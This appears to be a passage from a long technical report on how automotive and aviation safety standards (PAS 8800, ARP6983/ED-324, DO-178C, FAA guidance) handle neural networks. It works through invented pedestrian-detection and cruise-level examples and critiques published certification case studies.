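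Under ISO 26262, engineers break down a vehicle's safety requirements and allocate them to its parts. PAS 8800 adds a branch for the requirements they allocate to the AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the resulting life cycle as iterative and based on the V-model. The cycle starts with the safety requirements and an assurance argument, which is the AI system's equivalent of a safety case, and continues with data management and model development. Engineers also revise the requirements based on weaknesses they discover in operation.

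The committee took up some problems that earlier researchers had raised. One annex analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. Another covers identifying software units in a system based on neural networks, a question also raised at the SMILE workshops.

### One requirement from the hazard to the road

The following example takes a pedestrian-detection requirement through the main steps of PAS 8800. The carmaker and the figures are invented.

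The work begins outside PAS 8800, with the hazard that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. The carmaker decides to accept this no more than once in 10 million hours of driving. Its cars need to brake for a pedestrian about once in 1,000 hours. They have a camera with a DNN and a separate radar, and they brake if either finds the pedestrian in time. If the two sensors fail independently, the failure rate per hour is

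f = e · c · r

where e is the number of such encounters per hour, and c and r are the shares of pedestrians that the camera and the radar miss. The limit for f is 10⁻⁷ and e is 10⁻³. If the radar misses one pedestrian in 100, c can be at most

10⁻⁷ / (10⁻³ × 10⁻²) = 10⁻²

so the DNN has to find at least 99% of pedestrians in time. SMIRK's target of 93% had no such derivation behind it. Because the car brakes when either sensor responds, the carmaker also needs a separate limit on false alarms.

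**Requirements.** The engineers now refine the requirement by stating what "in time" means at each speed. They also expand the description of possible inputs, "city streets by day and night, in rain but not snow", to specify how much light there is, how hard it rains, what people wear, and how much of a person a parked car may hide.

PAS 8800 defines a separate life cycle for datasets, from safety analysis and requirements through design and verification to maintenance. In the safety analysis, the team asks how the data could cause the detector to miss someone. A careful analysis might have revealed SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker. The team could then require, say, 2,000 images of people in reflective workwear at all distances and light levels. Verification means checking that the dataset contains these images, and validation means checking that the requirement was the right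 one, perhaps by comparing the images with recordings from real streets.

The team still cannot photograph every combination of such factors. For medium-risk uses, TR 5469 suggests pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values from different factors to appear together at least once. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and if each factor has five values, each pair has 25 combinations, or 1,125 in all. One image covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen images could in theory cover them all. That would be too few for training, and pairwise coverage can miss a failure that needs three factors at once, such as a child in a dark coat at dusk.

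By the 3/p rule, the team needs about 300 independent encounters without a miss to claim with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100. That is easily manageable, whereas testing directly whether the vehicle meets its overall target would take 30 million hours.

**The assurance argument.** The saving depends on the assumption that camera and radar fail independently, and the test of the camera cannot establish that. PAS 8800 discusses the role of both quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and this is a case where the team needs both. Suppose that one encounter in 100 takes place in heavy rain, and that each sensor then misses one pedestrian in ten. Rain alone leads to a failure in

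0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

of all encounters, which uses up the whole allowance. The detector could still pass its own test. The argument therefore has to explain why bad conditions will not defeat both sensors, or the carmaker has to switch the function off in heavy rain.

**Operation.** After the cars go on sale, the team collects data from the road. It might look at cases where the radar tracked something moving at walking pace and the camera detected nothing. If these cases reveal a new weakness, the team assesses the risk and may retrain the network. PAS 8800 covers validation and approval of the retrained version before it goes back into cars. The team also re-evaluates the assurance argument periodically, even if nothing has gone wrong.

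### Who sets the target?

The carmaker in this example knew how often its cars meet pedestrians, how often the radar misses them and how much risk to accept, but real carmakers often don't. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive the car under certain conditions but can ask the driver to take over.

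The criticism is fair, and it also applies to the existing standards, since PAS 8800 relies on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for these figures. Salay and Czarnecki's redraft of ISO 26262 had left the same gap.

The framework proposes to remedy the missing error rates with statistical methods, which turned out to be largely the same for machine learning and for other technology, although networks need extra care, for instance to detect overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely. If that is right, the missing error rates are a general problem of automated driving, and a separate standard for DNNs would not solve it.

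### No details on deep neural networks

PAS 8800 is 172 pages long but contains few fixed thresholds for an assessor to check. The committee explains in the introduction that detailed requirements are not possible because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. The document instead provides principles for building an argument for each project. ISO also states that it covers established kinds of machine learning in general and does not focus on the details of specific methods, such as deep neural networks.

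This makes the document flexible, but it leaves the hard decisions to the carmaker and the assessor. Two assessors could disagree about whether the same 300 encounters were independent or varied enough. The approach resembles that of UL 4600, an American safety-case standard for driverless vehicles.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles and finds the solutions in both PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for them. Its example hazard is steering that responds too late because the model is slow to answer. PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. Carmakers also depend on the model's supplier for part of the evidence, and the paper concludes that safety engineers will have to work with such suppliers in a very different way.

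Published trials such as the battery estimator case study can show that engineers are able to follow the steps, but accident data is needed to show whether the steps make cars safer. Little of that data exists yet because the document dates from December 2024.

### Amendment or supplement?

PAS 8800 is a supplement, so ISO could publish it without changing ISO 26262, and programmers who write conventional brake software can ignore it. Its content still resembles an amendment, because "tailoring" ISO 26262 means using adapted versions of its clauses for the AI system. Salay and Czarnecki wanted to put such clauses into Part 6 of ISO 26262 itself, which for an engineer working on a DNN would mainly change which document to consult.

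One advantage of a separate document like PAS 8800 is that a committee can revise it without reopening ISO 26262. According to ISO, it marked PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, only 14 months after publication. It then abandoned two preliminary projects, PAS 8800-1 and PAS 8800-2, the latter on 16 March. In June its working group on AI started a technical report on applying PAS 8800 to automotive use cases.

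ISO apparently plans to continue the work of the abandoned projects in a different form. On 7 October 2026, it registered two new projects, 8800-1 and 8800-2, this time as full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms and concepts. Part 2 will set general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts can add detail for particular methods such as machine learning.

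ISO is also preparing a third edition of ISO 26262, which could include the rules for machine learning, but the plan for a separate series suggests that most of them will stay outside it. Given the order of work, the general requirements will probably come before the details for machine learning. Until then, a carmaker with a DNN has to decide for itself which error rate and which tests are good enough, and defend that choice to an assessor, if it has one.

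## A new aviation standard for machine learning that leaves the old ones in place

Aviation's counterpart to PAS 8800 is still a draft after seven years of work. In June 2019, EUROCAE and SAE International, the engineering association that publishes aviation's guidance on developing whole aircraft systems, formed a joint committee on AI. According to EUROCAE's *New working group*, the committee had six months to report on where the existing standards fall short, but it took 22. The report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), is numbered AIR6988 at SAE and ER-022 at EUROCAE.

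Warwick's trade-press article *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reports the committee's conclusion that existing standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry needs new means of compliance. The committee went on to draft a standard that works alongside the existing ones, though its conclusion could also be read as a call to replace them. SAE's summary of AIR6988 describes the aim as accommodating subsystems that use machine learning.

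### The gaps the committee found

An industry project had examined many of the same issues a year earlier. *AFE 87 Final Report* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) presents its findings for the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, a research consortium whose project members included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) lists six main concerns from AIR6988, which overlap heavily with those of the earlier project.

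| Concern | Why it is a problem |
|---|---|
| Development assurance | The existing methods were not designed for specifications made of data, or for the uncertainty that comes with them |
| Data-driven development | Engineers cannot capture requirements, trace them and represent the design in the usual way |
| Training data | Gaps or errors in the data can cause unintended behaviour |
| Unintended behaviour | Conventional checks are less likely to predict or detect it |
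| Explainability | Designers and pilots may not be able to interpret what the model does |
| Integration | Conventional systems around the model have to allow for its error rate |

Salay and colleagues had found similar gaps in ISO 26262. Redman and colleagues explain why two of them are especially awkward in aircraft.

One is unintended behaviour. Engineers normally use traceability and structural coverage to find code that isn't tied to any requirement, but neither method works on a network's weights, so an unwanted behaviour could stay hidden in them.

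The other difficulty is that redundancy in aircraft often means running the same software on several computers, which protects against hardware failures but not against errors in the software itself. Designers rely on development assurance to have removed those errors. If a runway detector fails to detect a wet runway, identical copies running on other computers will miss it too.

Redman and colleagues nevertheless wanted to keep the existing guidance, which they called "necessary but insufficient" for machine learning. In their view, any software or hardware that runs a network should still meet the intent of that guidance, and additional guidance should cover the data and training.

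Other organisations had already published guidance on that extra part. In *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues (2022) compared seven of these documents, including AMLAS, the DEEL white paper and the AFE 87 report, with the objectives planned for the new aviation standard. Only three of the documents covered more than half of the objectives. This suggests that the committee could not simply have adopted one of them, though low coverage does not mean that a document is poor, because the objectives were the committee's own.

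### A unit between the system and the software

Aircraft makers divide their work into levels. SAE's ARP4754 covers whole aircraft and their systems. Engineers split each system into items and apply DO-178C to the software items and DO-254 to the electronic hardware items.

A neural network does not fit neatly into this arrangement. One team might write the software that prepares the sensor readings while another designs the chip that runs the network. Each could meet its own standard without anyone checking whether the software and chip together give the right answer often enough.

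The draft standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, therefore adds a level in between. Its basic unit is the machine learning constituent, which groups one or more models with the data processing they need and treats them as a single thing for assurance. This is the same idea as the ML component. A constituent can contain several hardware and software items or be part of one item.

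The committee presented its seventh draft to the FAA in August 2025. It wrote in its slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), that the draft "does not disturb the existing eco-system of standards established at system level". This covers only the system level, but Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, report that DO-178C and DO-254 also remain unchanged.

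Inside the constituent, engineers follow a process called learning assurance. Under EASA's definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, the applicant must take planned, systematic steps to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The constituent must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise well enough and be robust enough.

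The first half closely resembles the FAA's definition of development assurance, with "learning" added. The rest is new, because conventional software standards don't cover how well a program generalises. "Enough" still needs a number, which has to come from the particular system's requirements.

The committee arranges the work in a W shape, which Durand and colleagues trace to EASA and Daedalean. In the left V, engineers design, train and check the model. In the right V, they turn the finished model into software or hardware for the aircraft and check it again.

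### Training a helicopter weight estimator

A helicopter gets lighter as it burns fuel and heavier when it picks up people or cargo, and its weight affects whether it can hover safely. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) works out how a company could comply with part of the draft, using a network that estimates this weight as its example. The paper comes from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. It concentrates on the right-hand V, so the safety analysis, requirements and data collection below are invented.

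**Safety analysis.** The engineers begin with the same hazard analysis they would use for any other system. Suppose a display shows the estimate to the pilot, who can compare it with the loading sheet. The engineers rate a misleading estimate as major, which makes the function level C. If they had rated it as hazardous, the function would be level B and they could not use the draft.

They then write requirements for the constituent, such as a maximum average error, and define its operational design domain, including the ranges of altitude, temperature and load. The constituent also includes the software that scales the sensor readings, because a mistake there would make the estimate wrong even if the network worked well.

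**Data management.** The team needs recordings of flights for which the true weight is known. They might weigh the helicopter before take-off and subtract the fuel it burns. They check these labels, make sure the recordings cover the whole domain, and divide them into training, validation and test sets. If nearly all the flights were half empty, the network would have few examples near the maximum weight, where a mistake could matter most.

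*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) shows what this checking can reveal. The team followed part of an earlier draft of the standard while building a ground-based camera system that detects intruding drones. Despite its title, the paper describes only a partial process and no certificate. Writing down the operational design domain still helped the team find a problem in their data. The domain required drones to appear evenly across the image, but when the team plotted their positions, 70% were in a narrow area at the centre. A network trained on these images might have learned to detect drones mainly there and missed those entering from the side.

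The team corrected this by surrounding each picture with background images and cropping a new frame at random, which changed the drone's position in the frame. This and other alterations more than tripled the size of the dataset. But the extra images show the same drones and flights, so they cannot count as independent tests. The team also split the data into training and test sets only after altering it. Unless they kept all versions of a picture in the same set, the network may have been trained on one version and tested on another.

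The real weight estimator takes 20 input features at each of 16 successive moments. Three LSTM layers, which are designed for sequences, process these inputs, and a final layer outputs a single weight.

**Verification.** Valot and colleagues tested the trained model on 4,288 samples and compared the errors with limits set by its designers. The average size of the error was 0.053 on the model's own output scale, below the limit of 0.07. R², the share of the variation in weight that the model accounts for, was 0.841, just above the required 0.83. The model passed on all eight measures, which completes the left-hand V.

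### Moving the model onto the aircraft

The tests so far apply to a model running in a training program on a powerful computer. The version on board runs on different hardware, often with less precise numbers, and may give slightly different answers.

Even the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits than this, but a network performs so many additions and multiplications that small differences can build up.

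To deal with this, the draft requires a model description at the midpoint of the W. The description specifies every operation in the network, how the operations connect, and the final weights. It leaves out anything that matters only for training. Programmers can then work from the description instead of trying to reproduce the training program.

How closely must the version on board match? A company could insist on identical results down to the last digit, but Valot and colleagues consider this very costly. It could also repeat all the original tests on the aircraft's computer. They propose a compromise in which the engineers work out how much difference the requirements can tolerate. Let f be the true weight, f₁ the trained model's estimate and f₂ the estimate on board. For every input,

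|f₂ − f| ≤ |f₁ − f| + |f₂ − f₁|

so the error on board can't exceed the original error plus the difference between the two versions. The average error is 0.053 and the limit is 0.07. If the two versions never differ by more than 0.017, the one on board must also meet the limit. Valot and colleagues repeat the calculation for each measure and keep the smallest result, which is 0.008 and comes from R².

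This margin is too generous because the formula behind it contains a mistake. R² depends on the squares of the errors. To calculate the most these can grow, Valot and colleagues use the model's average signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Suppose a model is 1 too high on one flight and 1 too low on another, and the version on board moves each estimate 0.1 further from the truth. The mean squared error rises by 0.21, from 1 to 1.21, but the formula allows for an increase of only 0.01. Using the average size of the error instead reduces the margin for the weight estimator from 0.008 to about 0.003.

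The table compares both margins with the largest difference Valot and colleagues measured for several number formats. The 32-bit version ran on an embedded processor, and the others on an ordinary server.

| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? | Within 0.003? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes | Yes |
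| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes | Borderline |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No | No |

The embedded version passes easily with either margin, so the mistake does not affect the main result. But the mistake would matter to a company that wanted to use 16-bit floating-point numbers to save memory. An assessor would have to check the mathematics as well as the test report.

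These differences were also measured only on the 4,288 test samples, and another input might produce a larger one. Valot and colleagues suggest that future research could prove an upper limit on the difference. This should be much easier than proving that a camera network recognises pedestrians, because engineers can state exactly what the onboard version is supposed to do, which is to match the trained model.

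### Where DO-178C and DO-254 take over

Once the model description exists, programmers can treat it much like any other specification. They write or generate code for each operation, trace the code to the description, review it and test it, all under DO-178C. If the team puts the network on a custom chip, the hardware follows DO-254. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes an accelerator for neural networks and calls adherence to both standards a key consideration in developing its compiler.

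Traceability works again in this part of the process because anyone can check that the code multiplies the right input by the right weight.

Implementing a trained model can still be hard. Valot and colleagues could not find a suitable open-source code generator for the weight estimator's LSTM layers, so they rebuilt the model by hand in SCADE, a design tool that generates C code. Belcaid and colleagues first produced ordinary C code for their drone detector, which was easy to trace but too slow to meet the 50-millisecond limit. Code for a graphics processor was fast enough but relied on a closed-source Nvidia library. The team wrote its own replacement for the library's matrix multiplication, which was slower than Nvidia's but still met the limit. They could then trace the source code to the model, but the tracing did not extend to Nvidia's drivers or hardware.

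So the old standards can be difficult to meet with the hardware that large networks need, even if the standards themselves don't change. DO-178C also contributes less to safety here than it does for conventional software. It can help show that the code runs the network faithfully, but not that the network's weight estimates are good enough. That evidence has to come from the left-hand V.

This division also lets the process account for the error rate, which DO-178C does not. In its slides, the committee says that a deployed model, like other software, is either correct or incorrect, but also that safety in machine learning means performance at set thresholds, with some error accepted. The weight estimator can therefore be "correct" when its estimates are slightly wrong but within the limits. Engineers set the limits based on what the system needs and pass the remaining error to the safety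 analysis.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is uneasy about the draft's emphasis on process and would prefer to focus on evaluating the finished model.

### Supplements and shared computers

Aviation has added to its software rules before without replacing them, as the three DO-178C supplements of 2011 show:

- The supplement on object-oriented programming adds objectives for its particular risks, such as whether one type of object can safely stand in for another.
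- The one on model-based development explains how to use models, such as control diagrams, as requirements or as part of the design.
- The formal methods supplement lets engineers replace some tests with proofs. Where they do, other checks take the place of structural coverage.

EUROCAE and RTCA are still adding to this family. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a new supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software, which went out for consultation in early 2025.

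A supplement to DO-178C, otherwise the obvious choice for neural networks too, would have covered only software. A constituent may also include hardware, and much of the work on data and training happens before anyone writes code for the aircraft.

Bezzecchi and colleagues compare the draft to DO-297, a 2005 document on integrated modular avionics, in which several functions share a computer instead of each having its own. DO-178C could cover each program and DO-254 could cover the electronics, but someone also had to show that one program could not take the memory or processing time that another needed. DO-297 provided a process for accepting the shared platform and each program separately, then checking them together. The older standards still applied to the software and hardware.

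The new draft is structured much like DO-297, with an extra level above two standards that stay as they are. The evidence is different, however, because people write the programs on a shared computer to meet explicit requirements, whereas the case for certifying a neural network rests largely on how it performs on a sample of data. DO-297 is a good precedent for adding a level, but it does not help decide how much test data is enough.

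### No standard for the most critical functions

The first issue covers only supervised learning, with all training finished before the system enters service, and goes no higher than level C or the equivalent levels for air traffic control. It leaves out cybersecurity and human factors, which new subgroups are studying. The committee intends to write a second issue that covers more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error.

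Level C is a sensible place to stop for now. On a large airliner, it corresponds to major failures. A company could realistically test how often those occur, but not how often catastrophic failures do. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, whose work involves both regulators and companies, has not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B.

The evidence for adding to the old standards instead of replacing them is therefore strongest for functions like the weight estimator, where a pilot or another system can catch a mistake. It is much weaker for a network that lands an airliner by itself. Everything in this draft is compatible with the view that such a network needs an entirely new kind of standard.

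Designers may be able to avoid the limit by adding a safety cage. Redman and colleagues thought a conventional monitor could keep a system safe if it could detect and stop dangerous outputs in time. They warned that the backup must be good enough for every situation the aircraft is expected to meet. Monitoring is easier for a weight estimator, whose output a simple program can check against the last known weight and the fuel burned, than for a camera system. Belcaid and colleagues wanted an independent monitor for their drone detector, but said it was challenging to find one without machine learning because detection depends on images.

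The limit also works differently in small aircraft. According to EUROCAE's annual report, a function whose failure would be catastrophic may need only level C assurance in many general aviation aircraft. Valot and colleagues describe the draft as limited to functions whose failure would be major or minor, but the committee's slides give the limit as an assurance level. If the final text also uses an assurance level, a company could apply the standard to a network whose failure might kill everyone in a small aeroplane, but not to one performing the same function in an airliner.

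### A publication date that keeps moving

Work on the draft has been slow. *SAE Update* (2024), from SAE International, reported that it was nearly ready for a vote by early 2024, with the FAA, EASA and Brazil's aviation authority advising. The first SAE ballot closed on 7 April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's own consultation, from August to mid-September, drew extensive further comments. The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026.

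| Date of forecast | Source | Expected publication |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Belcaid and colleagues | April to June 2025 |
| August 2025 | Committee slides | June 2026 |
| June 2026 | EUROCAE's annual report | July to September 2026 |
| October 2026 | EUROCAE's committee page | 31 December 2026 |

The standard's expected date moved back by 18 months over a 28-month period. As of late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, so its objectives could change. Its title has already narrowed. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called it a process standard for aeronautical products "implementing AI", while the current title refers only to machine learning.

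Amending the old standards might not have been quicker than writing a separate one, though that was clearly slow. The committee that produced DO-178C and its supplements worked from 2005 to 2011. EUROCAE set up a group to revise DO-254 in 2024 and expects the new edition in 2028. In 2025, another group agreed to reopen the supplement on model-based development, and the revised version should be ready in 2030. New aviation standards, amendments and replacements all take years because manufacturers, suppliers and regulators from many countries have to agree on them.

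A separate document at least confined the delay to machine learning. Companies writing conventional software could keep using DO-178C while the committee worked through its 1,800 comments. Replacing DO-178C for any software that contains a network would also have required the committee to agree on new rules for the ordinary code around the network.

Even if the standard is published in December, applicants will still lack some guidance. The reports with supporting information and worked use cases, which should help engineers apply the objectives to a real product, are not due until June 2027. EASA's proposed rules for AI already refer to the draft, but the standard isn't finished, so no company can yet certify a product against it. A company that wants to fly a neural network sooner must agree with a regulator on what evidence the regulator will accept.

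## A neural network accepted under existing US aviation rules

While the aviation committee was still revising its draft, the avionics maker Collins Aerospace reached an agreement of this kind with the FAA. It concerns Recommended Cruise Level, a function that uses a small neural network to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots. In September 2025 Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, presented the project as proof that existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms. But the agreement settles only how Collins can show that the network complies with the rules.

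### Suggesting an altitude

Thin air reduces drag, but a heavy aircraft needs denser air to hold it up. At a fixed Mach number and the wing's most efficient angle, the air pressure at the best altitude is proportional to the aircraft's weight. Pressure falls roughly exponentially with height, so as fuel burns off and the weight drops from W₁ to W₂, the best altitude rises by

Δh ≈ H · ln(W₁/W₂)

where H is about 21,000 feet at normal cruising altitudes. An aircraft that has burnt a tenth of its weight in fuel should therefore climb by about 2,200 feet. A real calculation also has to allow for wind, temperature and engine performance, and the conventional algorithm for it needs a lot of computing power. Collins used a compact network instead, much as researchers had replaced the ACAS Xu table with networks.

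Collins chose the function because it was undemanding. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, said at a conference panel that it offered pilots nothing new and that the aim was to test the certification path (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The function counts as DAL D, the lowest level with any software requirements, because it only makes recommendations and a pilot always decides whether to follow them. A bad suggestion would normally waste fuel, and air traffic control usually has to clear a change of altitude anyway.

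### What the issue paper settles

The FAA uses issue papers to resolve questions that its published guidance does not answer. The applicant and the FAA set out their positions on a particular project, and the final version records what they agreed. Collins began with a white paper on three subjects:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training procedure, including tools and settings
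- test results showing that the trained model meets its requirements for accuracy and reliability

Ford says Collins worked with the FAA for over a year. That work led to an issue paper, SP06883WI-Q, which records these kinds of evidence as a means of compliance for the cruise-level network. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of aircraft equipment. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA did not relax its demands on the network just because it was part of a larger piece of software.

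Before equipment covered by such an agreement can enter service, the company has to produce the evidence, the FAA has to approve the equipment, and someone has to get approval to install it in a particular aircraft type. Neither Ford nor Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the function has passed any of these steps or that pilots are using it. They also don't give the network's size, the amount of data or the test results, so an outsider cannot judge how well it works.

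The case is therefore good evidence that the FAA will negotiate over a neural network without waiting for a new standard, but it is not yet evidence that the resulting product is safe.

### Existing rules, except where they fail

The agreement follows the strategy in the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024. The roadmap's first principle is to use existing safety requirements, processes and methods unless they prove inadequate. The FAA expects its regulations to be adequate for networks that stop learning before they enter service, since the same rules also worked when software was introduced.

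The FAA is much less satisfied with the guidance supporting the regulations. The roadmap describes existing guidance on software and complex hardware as "not adequate" for learned systems, mainly because of the traceability problem. On its *Technical Discipline* page about machine learning, the FAA writes that assurance "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

The FAA treats the trained model as a mathematical function that needs new methods, and the software and hardware that run it as "entirely traditional". The draft standard ARP6983 makes almost the same division. So although the FAA works case by case, it too expects to supplement the old standards. It is also still studying, with NASA, Overarching Properties as an alternative where the usual methods don't fit.

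The roadmap's other main principle is to start where mistakes do little harm. The FAA names three uses of neural networks to learn from: replacing equations that are slow or impossible to solve, recognising features of an image, and perceiving an aircraft's surroundings. The cruise-level function is an example of the first.

The roadmap suggests that level D may be enough on a small drone, even for a system that could lead to loss of control. A company could therefore gain experience with a network that flies a drone long before the FAA would allow one to fly an airliner.

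### The FAA's case against judging the process

The FAA wants to evaluate the finished model instead of the process behind it, which makes sense because a good process can still produce a bad network. For instance, Cheng and colleagues examined motorway networks trained on the same data and found that not all of them were safe.

Bezzecchi and colleagues say that in meetings with industry, the FAA has described six properties that applicants should turn into requirements and then demonstrate in the deployed system. The table uses invented figures to apply these properties to a cruise-level network.

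| Property | What the FAA means | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | The average difference from the conventional algorithm is at most 200 feet |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain | It never suggests an altitude the aircraft cannot reach, and the software rejects impossible weights |
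| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | The average difference is also at most 200 feet on flights the developers have never used |
| Confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | With 95% confidence, fewer than one suggestion in 1,000 is wrong by more than 1,000 feet |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | A 1% change in weight moves the suggestion by about 200 feet |
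| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs | The data include every realistic combination of weight, temperature and wind |

Most of this is easy to check because engineers can compute the right answer with the conventional algorithm. By the 3/p rule, the confidence claim requires about 3,000 independent cases with no error over 1,000 feet. If the algorithm takes ten seconds per case, a computer can produce all the answers overnight.

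The sensitivity figure comes from the formula for Δh. If a 1% change in the aircraft's weight moved the suggested altitude by 2,000 feet, the network would clearly have learned something wrong. Engineers would have to measure the sensitivity before the software rounds the altitude, because rounding could turn a tiny change in weight into a jump from 34,000 to 35,000 feet.

Data completeness is harder, even with so few inputs. Liu's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* describes a common shortcut that takes the range of each input in the training data and treats every combination of values within those ranges as possible. But aircraft inputs are often correlated. If temperatures range from −56 °C to 15 °C and altitudes from sea level to 36,000 feet, the shortcut includes −56 °C at sea level. A verification tool might then report a failure that could never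 happen in flight.

Liu, who works at Collins but does not mention the cruise-level function, proposes the convex hull of the data instead. In two dimensions, this is the shape a rubber band would form around all the data points. It excludes −56 °C at sea level if no flight came near that combination. However, it also includes gaps between clusters of points, so engineers still have to check whether they have enough data there.

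FAA researchers have tried to turn two of the properties into formulas. According to Durand and colleagues, writing in 2023, the proposal uses R², the same measure required of the weight estimator, for how well a model fits, and a new indicator, S², for how well the training data cover the model's operating range. At that time, the approach worked only for a single neuron without an activation function, which is a weighted sum.

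The six properties are a sensible list, but they don't set thresholds for passing, and they suit this function better than most. Choosing Recommended Cruise Level avoided the hardest technical problem as well as the risk. A pedestrian or runway detector has no conventional algorithm to supply the right answers, and "all valid inputs" would mean every possible photograph of the domain.

Aviation has a good reason for relying on the development process, though, because the limit for catastrophic failures is too low to verify by testing. A 3,000-hour test without a failure can support a limit of one minor failure per 1,000 flight hours. The FAA's preference for evaluating the finished model is therefore most convincing for systems whose failure would be minor, which is where the FAA has started.

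### A runway sign reader at level D

*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* provides the kind of detail that is missing from the Collins case. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, researchers in Munich and at a NASA contractor, built a prototype that finds airport signs in camera images to find out whether a DNN could meet DO-178C as it stands.

The researchers considered three uses for the same network. In the first, the system reads signs aloud to a pilot, who can also see them, so it needs only level D. In the second, it detects "do not enter" signs and brakes if the pilot ignores a warning, which would require level C. In the third, it steers an aircraft with no pilot, which would require level A or B. The researchers attempted full compliance only for the first use.

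The network is YOLOv2, an older model from the same family as SMIRK's detector, and it takes images of 128 by 128 pixels as input. The team generated 500 labelled images of four airports in a flight simulator and used 275 for training, 75 for validation and 150 for testing. They took about 50 real images from videos of aircraft taxiing.

DO-178C calls for written requirements, but words cannot fully describe what a sign looks like. The team solved this by counting the training images as part of the requirements, as they had proposed in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2021). The table shows how this worked.

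| DO-178C objectives at level D | How the team met them | Was custom work needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Write high-level requirements | They combined written requirements with the training images | Yes |
| Check that requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable to the system's | Colleagues reviewed the images as well as the text | Yes |
| Show by testing that the code meets its requirements and copes with abnormal inputs | They ran the test images and set a pass mark of 95% | Yes, because some errors are allowed |
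| Have tests for every requirement | They sorted test images into folders by requirement, and colleagues reviewed them | A little |
| Define the software architecture, load the code and check it on the target computer | They left this out of the study | No, conventional methods apply |

Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a DNN can meet every objective required at level D. The same claim appears in slides from the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics, *Machine-Learning for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*. The claim is reasonable as a reading of the standard, but no authority has assessed the system, and the team did not carry out every objective.

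The test results are less convincing. The network scored over 99% against a target of 95%, but the team had repeatedly looked at its failures on the simulated test images, corrected the causes and tested again, so those images no longer gave an independent estimate of how well the network generalises. The team also used the real images for further training after testing with them.

The score is also misleading, because the team calls it "precision" but calculates it as correctly detected signs divided by signs present. A detector that found every sign and also drew boxes around parked vans would score 100%. Separate tests with abnormal images do penalise false detections, but a detector that never reported anything would pass those. An assessor who saw only that the team had met the testing objective would miss these problems, which tends to support the FAA's wish to examine the model's performance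 directly.

Tests normally reveal where code departs from its requirements. Because images counted as requirements here, the tests also revealed errors in the data that were supposed to define correct behaviour. When the network failed a test, one of the most common causes was an inaccurate box around a sign in the simulated data.

### Why level D is the easy level

DO-178C requires much less at level D than at level C. Level D does not require structural coverage or the verification of low-level requirements, the detailed ones from which programmers write code. These are among the hardest objectives for a network to meet, and Cofer (2023), a Collins engineer and Bezzecchi's co-author, also rejects structural coverage for networks. The runway sign reader meets DO-178C largely because level D omits these objectives.

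Dmitriev and colleagues list possible substitutes for level C and above. These include neuron coverage, which later research found to be a poor guide to safety, and a monitor that would raise an alarm when neurons produce values outside their normal range. Another idea is to avoid the level C objectives by using two dissimilar systems, each needing only level D, provided the systems fail independently.

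Success at level D therefore provides very little evidence that a neural network could be accepted at level A. More level D projects would not change this, because the missing methods only become necessary at higher levels. In 2024, the FAA hoped that with focused research, regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems within three to five years.

### Private agreements

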